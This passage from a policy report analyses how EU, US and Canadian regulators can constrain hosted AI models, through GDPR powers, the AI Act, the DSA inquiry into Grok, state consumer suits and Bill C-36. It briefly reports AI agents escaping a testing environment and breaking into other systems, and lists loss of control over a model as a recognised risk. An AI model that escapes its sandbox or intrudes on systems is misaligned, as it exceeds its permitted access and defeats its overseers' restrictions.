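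The fourth premise has the most support. Companies have used filters, refusals and web search to change what their systems say without withdrawing a model. These measures may leave the model flawed, but a hosted service does not need a perfect model if the surrounding software works. The provider of an agent also decides which tools, passwords and network connections it has, so it can cut off the agent's internet access without changing the weights. However, the Hugging Face break-in began with an escape from a testing environment, so a provider also has to check that its restrictions work.

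There is little evidence on whether the changes regulators require persist in later versions of a model, and retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. Regulators could write orders and tests that also cover later versions. Article 58 of the GDPR is flexible enough to allow this, so the lack of evidence comes more from how regulators have written their demands than from a limit on their powers.

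Together, the premises give privacy regulators grounds to control what a hosted service reveals, invents or depicts about identifiable people, but not model behaviour in general.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, whether or not they process personal data. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. The main ones are in four articles, listed by Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet:

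| Article | Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests to more than 30 providers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a serious risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

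The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

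Agents that break into other systems fit this law much better than they fit the GDPR. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale effects on public health, safety and security. The voluntary code of practice that helps providers comply lists cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as such risks. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

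Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because many of its duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and OpenAI's agent was being tested. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers medical advice and delusions. They affect public health, but a systemic risk must arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot can also give bad advice.

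The AI Office has less capacity than its powers suggest. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also has to learn of an incident before it can act on it. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

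The EU's AI Act now bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The European Parliament approved the ban on these "nudifier" apps in June (*AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect on 2 December. With Grok, privacy regulators had to derive such a prohibition from general rules on consent and fairness. An authority enforcing the new ban can skip that step, but it still needs a way to test whether a company's safeguards work.

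### The Digital Services Act inquiry into X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It covers Grok only through its connection with X. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an inquiry into Grok's use on X, and the inquiry was still unfinished in early December.

Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission disagreed, a platform could keep a risky feature out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product.

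The DSA is well suited to a tool that automatically publishes images on a social network. The Commission can demand changes to a platform's design and, if it finds a breach, fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But because the DSA is a law about platforms, it is harder to apply to the standalone Grok app, and it may not cover a chatbot's private medical advice.

The DSA is not necessarily faster than the GDPR either. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on scam advertisements about 31 months later, on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in about August 2028. The Commission could move faster on Grok because child abuse images are clearly illegal and the DSA allows urgent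 interim measures.

### Suits by US state attorneys general

US state attorneys general can sue AI companies under consumer protection laws, which generally ban unfair and deceptive business practices. These laws do not require proof that a harmful answer contains personal data. They are therefore better suited than privacy law to cases of dangerous medical advice or encouragement of delusions, especially if the company has advertised its chatbot as safe. Oregon and Virginia have used these laws against SpaceX over Grok's images.

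A lawsuit also gives a state access to evidence. OpenAI could refuse to let the Canadian regulators examine its systems, but a company risks penalties if it withholds documents that a US court has ordered it to produce. The state can ask the court to order product changes as well as payment, and the company may agree to those changes in a settlement.

The change a state can obtain depends partly on its legal claim. If the state argues only that a company deceived customers about safety, the company can fix the problem by advertising more honestly, without changing the model. The state has a better reason to demand different behaviour if it argues that the product causes serious harm and is therefore unfair.

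Texas took the first approach in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The state accused the company of exaggerating the software's accuracy. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it measured accuracy and to warn customers about harmful uses. These were level 2 changes, and the settlement did not set a maximum error rate.

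Companies can also argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech or that federal law shields them from liability for online content. Courts have not settled how far either defence applies to text a model generates. If a state wins, the judgment may bind the company only within that state, although the company may prefer to change the model everywhere rather than maintain a separate version for that state.

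### Giving Canada's regulator the power to order and fine

Some of the obstacles come from weak privacy laws, which governments can change. After X and xAI refused to suspend Grok's image tool, Canada's federal privacy commissioner again asked for the power to issue orders and impose penalties. The commissioner's office also wants companies to build privacy protections into their products and to assess high-risk activities in advance.

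Bill C-36 would allow a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission to issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences, according to the Government of Canada (2026). One member of the commission would take over many of the privacy commissioner's current functions.

In a backgrounder, the Government of Canada (2026) argues that a single body could deal better with problems that involve both privacy and safety, such as age checks and synthetic content. The legal scholar Michael Geist objects in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026) that this change would push out an experienced regulator and add to the work of an already overloaded one. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, is campaigning to keep privacy oversight with the privacy commissioner. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne,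 nevertheless called the bill a "pivotal step" and welcomed the recommendations it adopts (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

Members of Parliament were beginning to study Bill C-36 on 1 December, according to *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* (Morin, 2026). The Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but objects that the new commissioner would answer only to the government.

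An order-making power would have let the regulator turn its request to suspend Grok's image tool into a binding demand. But a regulator with that power may not use it, as British Columbia and Alberta showed in the ChatGPT case. Bill C-36 also doesn't contain a separate AI law like the one in its failed predecessor, C-27, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Under C-36, a regulator would still have to connect a model's behaviour to personal information. The government has proposed safety requirements for AI chatbots in separate legislation.

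### The EU's proposed changes to the GDPR

In the EU, the reform under discussion would make it easier to train models on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two changes as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains both:

- A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.
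- A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in training data.

The member states first rejected Article 88c in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their position went further than that of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who had supported the idea in February if the law added safeguards, as an article reposted by Nexa explains. Denmark then complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without Article 88c.

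Business groups made a similar case in September in *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a joint letter published by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ. They argued that the existing rules leave developers, especially small companies in central and eastern Europe, with long and uncertain legal assessments. They wanted the legal basis in a binding article, not just in the law's introductory text.

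They got much of what they wanted on 21 October, when the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that restored the provision as Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany's reported objections mainly concerned trade secrets and cookies, so its vote was not necessarily against AI training.

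The privacy group noyb argues that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful and mainly benefit large companies that have collected data for decades. Its founder, Max Schrems, called this "digital expropriation". In November, a broad coalition appealed to EU legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the Council negotiations, said the Council's position maintained "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

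The text is probably less sweeping than noyb fears. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because the article refers to the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out. People would also keep their right to object. But courts might take the new article as a sign that AI training should usually pass this test. That would weaken one of privacy regulators' main arguments against chatbot developers, that they lack a legal basis for training. The regulators' arguments about false statements, age checks and transparency would remain.

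The Council's exception for sensitive data would carry conditions that regulators could enforce. A company could use such data only if it was incidental and remained despite efforts to avoid collecting it. Once the company found the data, it would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible or disproportionate, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The business groups object that these conditions would force developers to search for sensitive information and document the results without making people much safer.

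None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the Council. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the political camps still disagreed widely in October. If the exception is adopted in its present form, the GDPR will contain an explicit rule about what an AI model may not output, which a regulator could enforce with a filter.
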